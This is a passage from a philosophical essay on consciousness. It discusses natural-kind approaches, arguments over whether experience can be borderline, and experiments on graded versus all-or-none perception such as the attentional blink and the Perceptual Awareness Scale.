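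Some philosophers reserve the term for kinds with an inner essence of this sort, but that would exclude biological species. Robins resemble each other because they inherited their features from common ancestors, and they needn't all share an ingredient that makes them robins. The philosopher Richard Boyd described a related possibility, the homeostatic property cluster, in which a natural process makes some features tend to bring about others. The features usually occur together as a result, though no one property accounts for all of them.

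A property cluster differs from a mere cluster concept because something in nature keeps its features together, whatever we call them. A biologist who identifies a robin by its song can therefore predict what its eggs will look like. Chairs, lamps and desks also overlap in various ways, but if we know only that something is furniture, we can infer little beyond the features we used to classify it.

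In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea define a natural kind as any collection of natural properties that occur together more often than chance would predict, for a single reason. That reason could be a shared essence, common descent, or a process that links the properties. If consciousness is a kind in this broad sense, researchers can look for what is sufficient for it without assuming that it has an essence.

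### From symptoms to a mechanism

Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an abdominal examination. Then researchers noticed two patterns. One variety spread in outbreaks, apparently through contaminated food or water. Another took longer to appear and had no obvious chain of infection, and researchers later linked it to blood transfusions. They looked for causes and found different viruses, first hepatitis A and B and later C. Doctors still use the symptoms as a rough guide, but they now test for the viruses and correct a diagnosis when the test result contradicts it.

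Bayne and Shea propose to study consciousness in the same way. Shea's *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (2012) describes the method in more detail. It goes roughly as follows.

1. *Start with clear cases.* If someone says that she sees a red cube, presses the right button, uses what she sees to plan an action or remembers it later, we assume that she was conscious of it. Each of these signs could mislead us.
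2. *Collect other markers.* In one experiment, a person hears a tone and gets a puff of air in the eye. If the puff comes while the tone is still sounding, she can learn to blink at the tone whether or not she can report the connection. If it comes shortly after the tone stops, she seems to learn only if she can report it. Learning across the gap is therefore a possible marker of consciousness.
3. *Look for markers that occur together.* They should coincide more often than chance would predict, and some of them should allow researchers to predict the others.
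4. *Look for whatever explains the pattern.* It might be a way of processing information, a rhythm in the brain or a pattern of connections between brain areas.
5. *Revise the starting cases.* If the mechanism is missing in someone who gave the usual signs, or present in someone who didn't, researchers may have to change their minds about those people.

Shea uses the history of genes to argue that researchers can find the mechanism by trusting what people report and later use it to overrule a report. Biologists first identified genes by the regular patterns in which parents pass on traits, and later discovered that the patterns depend on DNA. They can now identify stretches of DNA as genes even when those stretches don't produce the original patterns.

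Some invented figures show why this is consistent. Suppose that 100 people report seeing a flash, and that 95 of them also show a new marker. All 95 really saw the flash, but of the 5 without the marker, only 1 did. Then

Pr(saw it | report) = 96/100 = 0.96

Pr(didn't see it | report and no marker) = 4/5 = 0.8

Reports are an excellent sign in general and a poor one when the marker is missing. The figures show only that these two claims are compatible. Researchers would still need evidence that those four people saw nothing, which would have to come from knowing how the marker and the reports are produced. Ganesh adds a warning about this kind of revision. If a researcher uses a score to classify new cases and then adds those cases to the clear ones the score is based on, the boundary will look sharper than it is.

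The method also changes what it means to be a borderline case. In the table of five components, a system's status was unclear because it had too few components to count as conscious but too many to dismiss. Bayne and Shea think a creature would be borderline if the mechanism were only partly at work in it, regardless of how many markers it showed. A paralyzed patient might be fully conscious and show hardly any markers, just as someone can carry a hepatitis virus without turning yellow. They find the idea of borderline consciousness mildly counter-intuitive, but point out that biologists have had to accept borderline cases of life.

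Carruthers objects that "conscious" doesn't work like "water", because when we talk about our experiences we mean only their felt qualities, not whatever underlies them. Bayne and Shea reply that the felt qualities and what underlies them could be the same thing, so someone could mean both. They also doubt that reference depends on what people intend. I may intend to talk only about how my toothache feels and still be talking about a biological state whose nature I know nothing about. This seems to answer the objection, though it doesn't show that such a nature exists.

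### From humans to other creatures

Papineau's researcher had found a rhythm of 35 to 75 hertz in people and didn't know what to look for in a lobster. The natural-kind method gives her some guidance, which is to ask what the rhythm contributes in humans. If it matters only because it helps distant parts of the brain share information, and this sharing makes the markers occur together, then she should look for the sharing in the lobster. The European mains supply would then not qualify, because it has the frequency but doesn't share information between parts of a system.

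Bayne and Shea compare this to learning about nitrogen. People ordinarily encounter nitrogen only as a gas. Once chemists understood what gives it its properties, they could see that it doesn't have to be one. It is a gas only because of ordinary temperatures and pressures, and it can also be a liquid. Similarly, a certain type of neuron might be essential to consciousness in mammals only because mammals use it to carry out some process that an octopus carries out differently.

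This answers Papineau's complaint that we have hardly any prior idea of what consciousness does, because researchers could learn what it does from the markers as they go. It doesn't settle how close to the human case a system must be, and the lobster's nerves may share information more crudely than ours. Bayne and Shea admit that we might end up with a good test for mammals and little idea what to say about crustaceans.

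Another problem is that the markers may not occur together at all in very different systems. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* takes up Bayne and Shea's method and argues that researchers studying animals or artificial systems with different bodies, internal organization and ways of learning have to discover whether any cluster of properties supports explanations and predictions across all of them, as well as detect consciousness. It seems right to look for the cluster first, because there is little point in asking whether a lobster passes a test if nobody knows whether the test predicts anything in lobsters.

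### Kirk and the prawns

A cook once faced a charge of cruelty for putting live prawns on a hot plate, where they writhed. The case went no further because nobody could get expert advice on whether prawns feel pain. In *Zombies and Consciousness*, the philosopher Robert Kirk uses the story to separate two kinds of ignorance. We don't know everything about how a prawn's nervous system works, and we don't know which facts about it would matter to whether the prawn feels pain. He thinks the second problem is largely philosophical.

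In 1974 Kirk argued that zombies were logically possible. He now regrets this and thinks that the idea is incoherent, but he still states conditions for consciousness. The first is a "basic package" of capacities, and a creature that has it is what he calls a decider. The package is necessary and sufficient for perception in the full sense, but apparently not for *conscious* perception. That also requires "direct activity", in which incoming perceptual information acts on the system in an integrated way and isn't merely available for use. Put together:

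basic package + direct activity ⇔ perceptual consciousness

Kirk intends this to hold for any creature or machine, whatever it is made of, and thinks that quite simple animals may qualify. He doesn't believe in an inner light that a complete description would leave out, but he still thinks the question of what is sufficient for consciousness has a good answer, which shows that the two attitudes are compatible.

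His conditions aren't sharp, either. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Zombies and Consciousness* quotes him as wanting "broad necessary and sufficient conditions" in everyday psychological terms, and as saying that those terms become less and less appropriate for simpler creatures. So somewhere between people and microbes, it may become unclear whether a creature is a decider.

The conditions could still be wrong. Kirk says his account ultimately depends on his argument against zombies, so anyone who still finds zombies conceivable will deny that the conditions are *necessarily* sufficient for experience. But they could accept as a law of nature that anything meeting the conditions has experience, which would be enough to answer the question about prawns.

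### What would defeat this view

The method would fail if researchers looked beyond healthy adults and found that the markers (learning across the gap, reporting, planning and remembering) varied independently. There would then be no pattern to explain. Healthy adults would still be clear cases, but any sufficient condition we drew from them would only describe healthy adults, and Papineau would have been right about all the other cases.

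Researchers might also find more than one mechanism that fits. Shea imagines that local loops of activity in the brain explain some of the markers, while long-range connections that make information widely available explain the others. In most people the two occur together, so either could be what makes them conscious. If a patient had only the local loops, whether the patient was conscious would depend on which mechanism "conscious" refers to. Shea suggests that it refers to whatever makes our predictions about conscious states succeed, which might be the loops, but he allows that they might be just a stage before consciousness. If both mechanisms supported our predictions equally well, nothing in the data would make one of them, rather than the other, consciousness.

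This has happened with other words. "Jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look much alike. Hepatitis, which Bayne and Shea use as their model of success, turned out to be several diseases. Doctors can say what is sufficient for each, so in a way the search for sufficient conditions succeeded. But asking whether a patient had hepatitis was no longer precise enough, and doctors had to ask which kind.

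Bayne and Shea report that Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues already want to divide "consciousness" in this way, mainly into the wide availability of information and a system's monitoring of itself. Bayne and Shea think this is premature, because nobody has shown that these two capacities together account for everything people were asking about. The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that the method can get started, since researchers disagree about which signs to trust, and different starting points might lead them to different clusters. Bayne and Shea answer that the starting points overlap a good deal, and that if there is a kind to find, researchers who start with different signs should arrive at the same one, though they concede that the only way to find out is to try the method.

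## Whether experience can be borderline

Bayne and Shea find borderline consciousness mildly counter-intuitive. Other philosophers think it makes no sense. If they are right, the comparison with the half-built car fails at an important point, because every system either has experiences or lacks them. Someone who built a mind in small enough steps would switch experience on at one particular step. A neighbour who had read the whole table and asked "But is it conscious yet?" would still be asking about a fact.

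### One neuron at a time

Suppose an engineer builds a working copy of an adult human brain by adding and connecting one neuron at a time. She starts with a single cell in a dish, which hardly anyone thinks has experiences. The finished brain is awake and has a headache. Her systems gradually become able to do more, unlike the brain in Hinton's thought experiment, which worked the same way throughout because each device did the job of the cell it replaced.

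Someone could argue about them as follows.

1. The single cell isn't conscious.
2. Adding one neuron never turns a system that isn't conscious into one that is.
3. So the finished brain isn't conscious.

The same form of argument would show that no number of grains makes a heap, so something must be wrong with it. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) sets out the possible answers to which systems are conscious. Three of them apply to the series as follows.

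| Answer | What it says about the series | Why it is hard to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp jump | One particular neuron makes the difference | Hardly anything else changes at that step |
| Borderline zone | Some systems in the middle are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not | Nobody can imagine being one of them |
| Consciousness throughout | The single cell is already conscious | Electrons presumably are too |

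The remaining answer is that nothing is conscious, not even the finished brain. Schwitzgebel thinks that people who say this still need some word for what waking adults have and stones lack, and that we can ask the same question about whatever that word refers to. (Some philosophers believe that even "bald" has an exact boundary, which nobody can find. They can still ask whether "conscious" is more like "bald" or more like "exactly equal to four".)

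A sharp boundary would help anyone who wants a minimal sufficient condition. If every collection of neurons either had experiences or lacked them, then among the collections in the finished brain that would be conscious by themselves, at least one would have the fewest cells. That collection would be minimal even if no one could identify it, because any smaller part of it would lack experience. If there is a borderline zone, there may be no fact about which collection that is. But even with a sharp boundary, the neuron that made the difference needn't be special. If the engineer had started at the back of the brain instead of the front, a different neuron would probably have made the difference.

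### The cost of a sharp jump

Perhaps a growing brain becomes conscious suddenly, much as cooling water changes little until it reaches 0°C and then turns to ice. But Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing takes time and involves intermediate states. If experience has to begin without a millisecond of transition, its boundary must be sharper than that of any ordinary brain process.

His main objection is that many properties change together when water freezes. Ice can be cut into blocks, for example, and a coin will rest on it. If experience began in this way, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change suddenly at the same time. A lot does change when people wake up, but they often have experiences in their sleep, so experience doesn't generally begin at waking. Under anaesthesia, different brain networks change at different times. Nor is there an obvious gap between animals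 with signs of consciousness and animals without them, or a moment in a fetus's development when everything changes.

Someone who still believes in a large, sudden change could say that experience begins while memory, attention and planning stay almost the same. Experience would then have little effect on what we do, and we could learn little from our usual evidence about when it began.

The jump could instead be tiny. A person with one penny is almost as poor as a person with none, but she has some money. Similarly, you might imagine your visual field shrinking to a grey dot, which then disappears. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View. It explains why nobody notices a big change, but it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard can see a good deal, so if it has visual experience, we would expect more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. We might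 have to look at something as simple as a thermostat to find so little experience, and then we would be close to saying that everything is conscious.

This argument assumes that a creature's experience is roughly as rich as what its senses detect. But our brains process a lot of visual information that we never experience, and a lizard might experience almost none of the visual information its brain processes. It would be odd for a lizard to detect so much and experience only a faint dot, but we know too little about lizards to rule it out.

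The problem also remains if everything is conscious. If two electrons each have experiences, we can ask whether the pair has an experience of its own. If every collection of particles has its own experience, however scattered the particles are, then each particle in your body belongs to something like 10^(10^79) conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather exclude the scattered collections, so they need a boundary too. In the engineer's series, they have to say when the brain *as a whole* begins to have experiences, and whether that change is sharp.

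### Why a halfway case seems impossible

People who think experience has no borderline cases usually begin by asking us to imagine one. Schwitzgebel did this himself in a blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009). He could imagine a partly melted bottle hanging half out of a backpack, so that it was unclear whether the bottle was in it. But when he imagined a tiny speck of visual experience, or a hazy or gappy one, it was still plainly an experience. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all.

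In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) considers some apparent borderline cases of experience. If a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked, you may be unsure whether you feel pain or only pressure, but you certainly feel something. A volunteer listening through headphones for very faint sounds may be unsure whether she has just heard one. Tye says that if she didn't, she heard silence, which is also an experience. He cites an experiment in which people judged one long silence to be longer than two short silences with the same total length. People make the same mistake about sounds, which suggests that they perceive silence rather than merely failing to hear anything.

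The experiment is good evidence that people can hear silence. But the volunteer is awake and can feel the headphones, so she would be definitely conscious whatever we said about the sound. We therefore learn little from the example about a person falling asleep or a system halfway through the engineer's series. Tye once used a tone fading into silence as an example of borderline consciousness. In another blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel recalls that Tye used to defend borderline cases, so the two philosophers have more or less swapped positions.

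### From the intuition to an argument

Michael Antony turned the intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He gives four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case and argues that the concept of a conscious state fails some of them. On Schwitzgebel's account, the main difficulty is finding something to vary. We understand how "bald" can have borderline cases because we can imagine a row of men with less and less hair. But we can't gradually add a point of view, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. We can gradually add neurons, but our concept of consciousness doesn't tell us that neurons have anything to do with it, since dualists and physicalists share the concept and disagree about whether they do.

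Antony's *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) concludes that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are false. These versions connect consciousness to complex physical or functional properties, which usually have borderline cases. The problem extends to dualism because a law linking a brain process to experience leaves it unclear what happens when the process is only partly there.

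Simon thinks Antony's conditions need repair and offers a different argument, which starts from how we recognize borderline cases. If we learn that Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of ordinary European men. The sentence "Al is a borderline case" only states that he is one, without showing us why. The argument then goes roughly like this.

1. Every borderline case of a word fits some description that would show a fully competent speaker why it is borderline.
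2. Zombies are conceivable. So from a purely physical description, even a perfect speaker couldn't deduce that anything has experiences, or even that it is not definitely a zombie.
3. If a physical description showed that something was a borderline case of consciousness, a perfect speaker could deduce from it that the thing was not definitely a zombie.
4. So no physical description shows this.
5. Nobody has found another kind of description that does.
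6. So consciousness has no borderline cases.

In support of step 5, Simon considers descriptions such as "gradually falling asleep", which don't show that anything is borderline because experience might stop at an exact moment unknown to us. Other descriptions raise the same problem again. If someone says it is borderline whether a creature feels pain or nothing at all, we still need to know what makes a case of *pain* borderline in that way.

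Simon's argument requires only that zombies be conceivable, so Papineau's view that they are conceivable but impossible answers Chalmers's argument but not Simon's. Papineau would have to reject step 1 or find a description that Simon has missed.

Step 1 is easy to doubt. If step 2 is right, no physical description can show us why a waking adult is a *clear* case of consciousness, even though she is one. Simon would answer that vagueness differs from consciousness because it concerns how we ought to use our words, so competent speakers must be able to respond to it. This is plausible for "tall" but less so for a word whose meaning depends on a thing's hidden nature. Simon allows that a glass of three-quarters water and one-quarter lookalike liquid may be a borderline case of "water", and that a competent speaker may not realize this. He thinks "conscious" is different because hardly any rules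 for using it connect it to anything physical. Bayne and Shea would disagree, since they think the word may refer to whatever mechanism explains the clear cases. If they are right, a creature with only part of the mechanism could be a borderline case even though no description of it would strike us as halfway between experience and its absence.

### Tye's solution

Tye agrees that experience is sharp but thinks that every plausible physical basis for it is vague. Suppose consciousness were a brain rhythm near 40 hertz. A rhythm of exactly 40 hertz would be no better a candidate than one of 40.0001 hertz, and consciousness can't be identical to both. So it would have to be a rhythm of *about* 40 hertz, which has borderline cases. Tye finds it just as hard to believe that something sharp and non-physical suddenly appeared during evolution.

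Tye concludes that something with no borderline cases was there all along. He thinks the smallest parts of matter have a basic feature he calls consciousness*, which has no content and doesn't come in different kinds. An experience of red is a state that has consciousness* and also represents red. The particles in a rock have consciousness*, but the rock has no experiences. A complex state acquires consciousness* from its parts only when it is in a global workspace and its contents are widely available. Tye compares this to a group of graceful dancers, whose dance as a whole may not be graceful, depending on how they move together.

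The obvious objection is that Tye's view adds a new basic property that every electron has. Schwitzgebel prefers his own view partly because it doesn't need one. A more serious worry is that the new property may not give Tye the sharp boundary he wants. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Tye's 2021 book of the same name, points out that it can be vague whether a state is available in the right way. It therefore seems arbitrary which states acquire consciousness*, just as Tye thinks a sharp physical boundary would be arbitrary. In the engineer's series, the particles have consciousness* from the beginning, but we still have to ask at which step the brain as a whole acquires it.

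Tye answers that a state acquires consciousness* only when it *definitely* meets the condition. He compares this to a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, so everyone is either in the club or out of it. But there is no exact point at which a person becomes definitely good-looking, just as no exact number of grains makes a pile clearly a heap. The nightclub has a sharp boundary because a doorman decides about each person. Consciousness* would need a natural process that draws a similarly sharp boundary, and Tye doesn't explain how one could, so he is left with an unexplained jump of the kind he wanted to avoid.

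### Why imagining might fail anyway

Schwitzgebel thinks we should expect borderline cases because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. For example, information can be available to more or fewer parts of a brain, and an animal can learn more or less flexibly. He accepts that nobody can imagine what it is like to be in a borderline state, but he thinks we shouldn't try. A borderline state isn't definitely like anything, so if we imagine what it is like, we are imagining a clear case. Trying to remember one fails for the same reason. He compares relying on imagination or memory to looking through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. You would never see a borderline case, but you shouldn't conclude there are none.

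A review of Tye's book makes a similar suggestion, using an idea from Thomas Nagel. When we imagine an experience from the inside, we put ourselves in a state that resembles it. If the experience is borderline, our imagining may be borderline too, and so at best a borderline success. We can also imagine a state from the outside, such as by picturing information that reaches some parts of a brain and not others. On many theories, that might be all there is to imagining a borderline case.

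We can state Schwitzgebel's reply in terms of probability. Let B be the claim that there are borderline cases, and F the fact that nobody can imagine one from the inside. Then

Pr(B | F) / Pr(not B | F) = [Pr(F | B) / Pr(F | not B)] × [Pr(B) / Pr(not B)]

If Schwitzgebel is right, we would expect to fail to imagine a borderline case just as surely if there are some as if there are none. The first fraction on the right is then about 1, so our failure gives us no reason to change our minds. Schwitzgebel agrees that this failure doesn't support his view.

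Tye thinks we can tell just by reflecting that there are no borderline experiences, just as we can tell that no surface is both red and green all over. But Schwitzgebel has explained why we would be unable to imagine borderline experiences even if they existed, and nobody has given a similar explanation for red and green. Until someone does, we have less reason to trust our impression about experience than our impression about colors.

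Schwitzgebel also considers a more difficult objection. If one bald man has slightly more hair than another, we can see that he is closer to being a borderline case. But a faint experience doesn't seem any closer to being a borderline experience than a vivid one. Schwitzgebel replies that cars, motorcycles and buses are all equally vehicles, though a piece of cardboard used as a sled may be a borderline case. He also suggests that fainter or less widely available experiences may be closer to the border. The comparison with vehicles answers the objection, but we know what makes the cardboard a borderline vehicle, whereas we have no equally good example of a borderline experience.

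A theory of consciousness might identify a borderline case. Schwitzgebel imagines learning that a workspace of size X is definitely conscious and one of size X − 1000 is definitely not, with no sudden change in between. Researchers could then study systems of size X − 360 and X − 742 without imagining being one. Ganesh leaves open whether people can ever pick out borderline cases in advance or can only find them afterwards with a measure built from clear cases, which would be enough for Schwitzgebel.

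So the reply seems to succeed against the argument from imagination, but it doesn't show that there are borderline cases. To show that, Schwitzgebel relies on the fact that the physical basis of consciousness varies gradually, but a gradual change can still produce a sharp cutoff. The laws linking physical states to experience could in principle have an exact threshold, and integrated information theory already has one at zero. If experience is identical to a process such as broadcasting in the brain, it must be borderline whenever the process is. But a dualist who believes in exact laws needn't accept that experience is ever borderline. Schwitzgebel says from the start that he assumes a broadly naturalistic view of consciousness, and his argument is much stronger for people who share it.

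### Degrees and other kinds of uncertainty

Experience could come in degrees and still have no borderline cases, just as a jar can hold more or fewer coins but must hold either some or none. Simon accepts that experience may be more or less intense, but denies that it can be more or less *true* that someone has it. Tye denies even that one creature can be more conscious than another. He says that a person looking round a room is conscious of more than a person who is just waking up, but is not more conscious. Schwitzgebel refers readers to Andrew Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* for a general discussion that distinguishes having degrees from having borderline cases. Other properties illustrate all four combinations of having or lacking degrees and having or lacking borderline cases.

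| | No borderline cases | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in degrees | having money (nearly) | being bald |
| Doesn't come in degrees | being exactly four | being a vehicle |

A fading experience might therefore have been definite until it stopped, and a fast change might still have included a short borderline stage.

Papineau describes a different kind of indeterminacy, in which it is unsettled which property a word refers to. In a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes, he imagines that the Inuit had a word for whale oil and that traders then brought them a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word might have meant oil from whales or anything that did the same job, and probably nothing had settled which. The new product wasn't halfway between being whale oil and not being whale oil. Similarly, Block's android Data might definitely have one of the properties that "conscious"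 could refer to and definitely lack another. Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is unsettled in this way, but he points out that his argument would still work if it were, as long as each candidate property has borderline cases. Simon's argument is also compatible with Papineau's view, because Simon denies only that "conscious" is vague, not that it could be indeterminate in other ways.

Machines could make the question of borderline cases harder to avoid. In another post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel notes that an engineer could build a system in which some information reaches only some of the later processes, rather than all or none of them. He thinks such a system might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. But in *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) also lists being definitely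 present or absent among ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and argues that we can't learn which of them are essential by introspection or by analysing the concept.

### What would settle it

To tell whether experience can be borderline, researchers would first need to know which process matters for consciousness, and then whether it can be partly present. If it always switched on completely, and memory, attention and reports changed with it during sleep, under anaesthesia and in development, that would be good evidence that borderline states are at least rare. If the process instead faded in gradually and the signs of consciousness appeared at different times, a physicalist would have good reason to accept a borderline zone. A dualist could still say that experience began at some exact point.

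To rule that out, someone would have to show that experience is identical to the process, and they couldn't show this from recordings of the process alone. A philosopher could also settle the question the other way by finding a contradiction in the idea of a borderline experience, not just a difficulty in picturing one.

A person's own report wouldn't be enough to settle whether her experience was borderline. If she says she only half saw a flash, she may have had a definite but faint experience, or a definite experience of something unclear. But researchers can find out whether her ability to identify the flash and her brain's response to it each fade gradually or disappear all at once.

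## What experiments on partial perception show

If a mind can be half-finished, as a car can, then half-finished perception should leave a person in a partial state, or in a different state from the usual one. Psychologists can test something close to this by presenting words, shapes and sounds that people can barely perceive. A volunteer might see a whole word faintly, see parts of it clearly, or see it on some trials and miss it on others.

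### Words that people see or miss

People looking for two targets in a rapid stream of items often miss the second if it comes less than about half a second after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. The second target can be the same whether a person sees it or misses it, so researchers can look for what differs in the person.

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene used the blink and asked people to rate how visible the second target, a word, had been. The scale had 21 positions, with labels only at the two ends, according to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure experience. People hardly ever used the middle of the scale, where a half-seen word would go. They either identified the word as well as they identified words outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

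Sergent and Dehaene also tried hiding words with a mask, an image that appears right after the word. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* points out that people gave those words middling ratings, so they were able to use the whole scale. This counts against the idea that people avoid the middle of any scale that has no labels there.

The difference between masking and the attentional blink may explain the result. A mask interferes with the processing of the word, whereas in the attentional blink the person's attention is still occupied with the first target. If her attention usually either reaches the word in time or doesn't, her ratings will fall into two groups, even if people can partly see words in other conditions.

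Ratings don't always fall into two groups during the attentional blink, either. In *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) found that volunteers gave intermediate ratings to both single characters and words.

In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) presents brain recordings from an experiment on the blink that he published with Sergent and Sylvain Baillet in 2005. The brain's electrical response was the same for seen and missed words at 96 and 180 milliseconds. The responses suddenly diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and the difference became all-or-none in waves at 436 and 576 milliseconds. So a missed word still gets through the early stages of vision. This fits the functional account, since part of the process happens without the rest.

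### Four steps from nothing to clear

Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, challenged Sergent and Dehaene by comparing different ways of reporting in a visual task. They found that people do report experiences of intermediate clarity. Much of the later evidence for such experiences comes from the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed with the help of volunteers. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, they showed the volunteers triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and asked them to describe how clear each one was. Everyone chose a scale with several points, and most agreed on four. The published version describes the four points roughly as follows:

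| Rating | What the volunteer is told it means |
|---|---|
| No experience | You had no impression of the stimulus, and any answer is a guess |
| Brief glimpse | You felt that something appeared but can't say anything more about it |
| Almost clear experience | Some aspects were more vivid than others, and you are almost certain of your answer |
| Clear experience | The stimulus was unambiguous, and you have no doubt about your answer |

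The more clearly people said they saw a shape, the faster and more accurately they identified it, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. The scale can also pick up weak experiences that a yes-or-no question would miss. People with blindsight can respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. *Seeing without Seeing?* used the scale with one such patient, GR, and concluded that GR had degraded conscious vision there, so GR had seen some things faintly while reporting seeing nothing.

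It is still hard to know what someone means by "brief glimpse". Suppose a red square flashes on the screen and a volunteer chooses that rating. Her experience of the square may itself have been partial. Or she may have had a definite experience of something dim and shapeless, just as a sailor who sees a ship badly in fog still definitely sees a grey smudge. Or she may have seen something, been unable to tell whether it was the square or the mask, and chosen the second rating because it seemed safest. In all three cases, she might be faster and more accurate with clearer squares.

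*Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* similarly argues that current methods can't distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of something that is itself more or less clear. This seems right about ratings. *Modelling visibility judgments* found that a model with only continuous quantities describes people's visibility ratings well, but for the same reason, we can't learn much from this about whether awareness is graded. The evidence that reaches a person may vary continuously even if she definitely sees either something or nothing.

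The wording of the scale adds to the problem. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* objects that the four descriptions switch between how the stimulus looked and how sure the volunteer is of her answer. These can differ, since someone may see a very faint shape and be certain that it was a triangle. The number of points on the scale also matters. Pretorius (2014), in *Is Conscious Perception a Continuous or Dichotomous Phenomenon?*, tested scales of four different lengths on 32 people, eight per scale. People reported degraded experience on every scale, but the proportion of such reports varied. With so few people per scale, the exact proportions are uncertain, but the result makes it harder to dismiss all the middling ratings as a product of one questionnaire.

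### Seeing the letters without reading the word

In 2010 Sid Kouider and colleagues proposed a way for both sides to be partly right. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* summarizes their partial awareness hypothesis, on which the features of a stimulus can enter awareness separately. Someone might see the colour of a word but not its letters, or recognize some letters without reading the word. Her experience as a whole would then be partial even if she either definitely saw or definitely missed each feature.

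A simple calculation shows how this could produce middling ratings. Suppose a word has four features, namely its colour, outline, letters and meaning, and that a person becomes aware of each on half of the trials, independently of the others. The chance that she is aware of exactly k features is

Pr(k) = (4 choose k) / 16

She is aware of none on 1 trial in 16 and of all four on 1 in 16. On the other 14, she is aware of some but not all. If she rates the word as a whole, she will mostly use the middle of the scale, although she has never half seen a feature. If the features always entered awareness together, she would use only the ends. (Real features aren't independent, because it is hard to read a word without seeing any of its letters, but they don't need to be independent for some glances to be partial.)

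A person who sees a row of letters but can't make out the word may still be able to say whether the letters were capitals. So a partial process can produce a different state rather than a faint version of the full one, just as an engine without a car can run a generator.

Researchers can test the hypothesis by asking people about each feature separately. Ramsøy and Overgaard originally collected separate ratings for colour, shape and position. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* notes this in criticizing researchers who ask only about the stimulus as a whole. We can't tell from a single overall rating whether a person saw two features clearly or four features dimly.

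Some evidence suggests that at least some weak experiences are dim all over. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* studied figures that people see but nobody drew, such as a triangle that appears between three notched discs. The brain has to combine the parts to see one. The study found that even weak experiences were enough to create the illusory figures, which then affected how people saw real lines. It concluded, while cautioning about possible confounds, that weak experiences are unclear as wholes and not made up of clear fragments. This counts against treating every unclear experience as a mixture of seen and unseen features, though some may still be mixtures.

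Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, offer another explanation of the mixed results. They suggest that awareness of simple features such as colour is graded, while awareness of meanings is all-or-none. In one experiment behind this idea, people saw coloured digits very briefly and judged either their colour or whether the number was larger than five. As display time increased, visibility rose more gradually when people judged the colour than when they judged the number. Windey and Cleeremans think this reflects different stages of processing. An early stage can represent a colour more or less precisely, but a person has to recognize which number they are seeing to grasp what it means.

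The questions people had to answer may also have affected the results. Colours shade into one another, whereas a digit is either larger than five or not, so the question about digits may have encouraged people to think in terms of two outcomes. The level of processing can't be the whole explanation, because Sergent and Dehaene used words in both the attentional blink and masking, and only the masked words got many middling ratings.

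In *The Emergence of Visual Awareness*, Kiefer and Kammer (2017) masked words in different ways and asked people different questions about them, such as whether anything had appeared or whether the letters were capitals. With some masks, people needed clearly different amounts of time for different questions, so awareness of the word seemed to build up in stages. With others, the times were closer together. A more recent experiment, *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes*, found that awareness of a scene's overall content was more graded when people had a demanding second task to do. If changing the mask or adding a second task can make awareness look more or less abrupt, there is probably no single answer to whether perception is gradual.

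### A split near the hearing threshold

Experiments on vision also leave open whether the split comes from perceiving something or from having to decide what to report. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues examined this with sounds in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021). Twenty people listened to two French vowels in continuous noise while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Each vowel lasted 200 milliseconds and was played at one of five volumes, from 13 to 5 decibels below the noise. In the active session, people identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In the passive session, they heard the same sounds but had other tasks.

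The researchers wanted to know whether the brain's response grew smoothly with the sound or switched between two states, so they measured how much the response to the same sound varied from trial to trial. The average response can't distinguish these possibilities. If a sound near the threshold produces an average response of 5, it may have produced about 5 every time, or 10 half of the time and 0 otherwise.

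The reasoning is easy to put into a formula. Suppose the response is near h with probability p and near l otherwise, with ordinary noise of standard deviation s in both cases. Then

variance = s² + p(1 − p)(h − l)²

The last term is largest at the threshold, where people hear the sound on half of the trials (p = 0.5). With l = 0, h = 10 and s = 2, the standard deviation is about 5.4 at the threshold and 2 when people always or never hear the sound. If the response simply grew with the sound and had constant noise, the standard deviation would not peak at the threshold.

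The peak appeared. For roughly the first 250 milliseconds, a smooth model fitted the responses better than a model with two states. From about 250 to 700 milliseconds, the two-state model fitted better, and for most of that time there was a more than 95 per cent chance that it was the more common pattern. On trials where people said they had heard nothing, activity stayed about the same however strong the vowel was. The two-state model also predicted which vowels people would say they had heard, though the researchers hadn't used any reports to fit it. Given one heard and one missed vowel of the same strength, it would have correctly identified which was which more than 75 per cent of the time.

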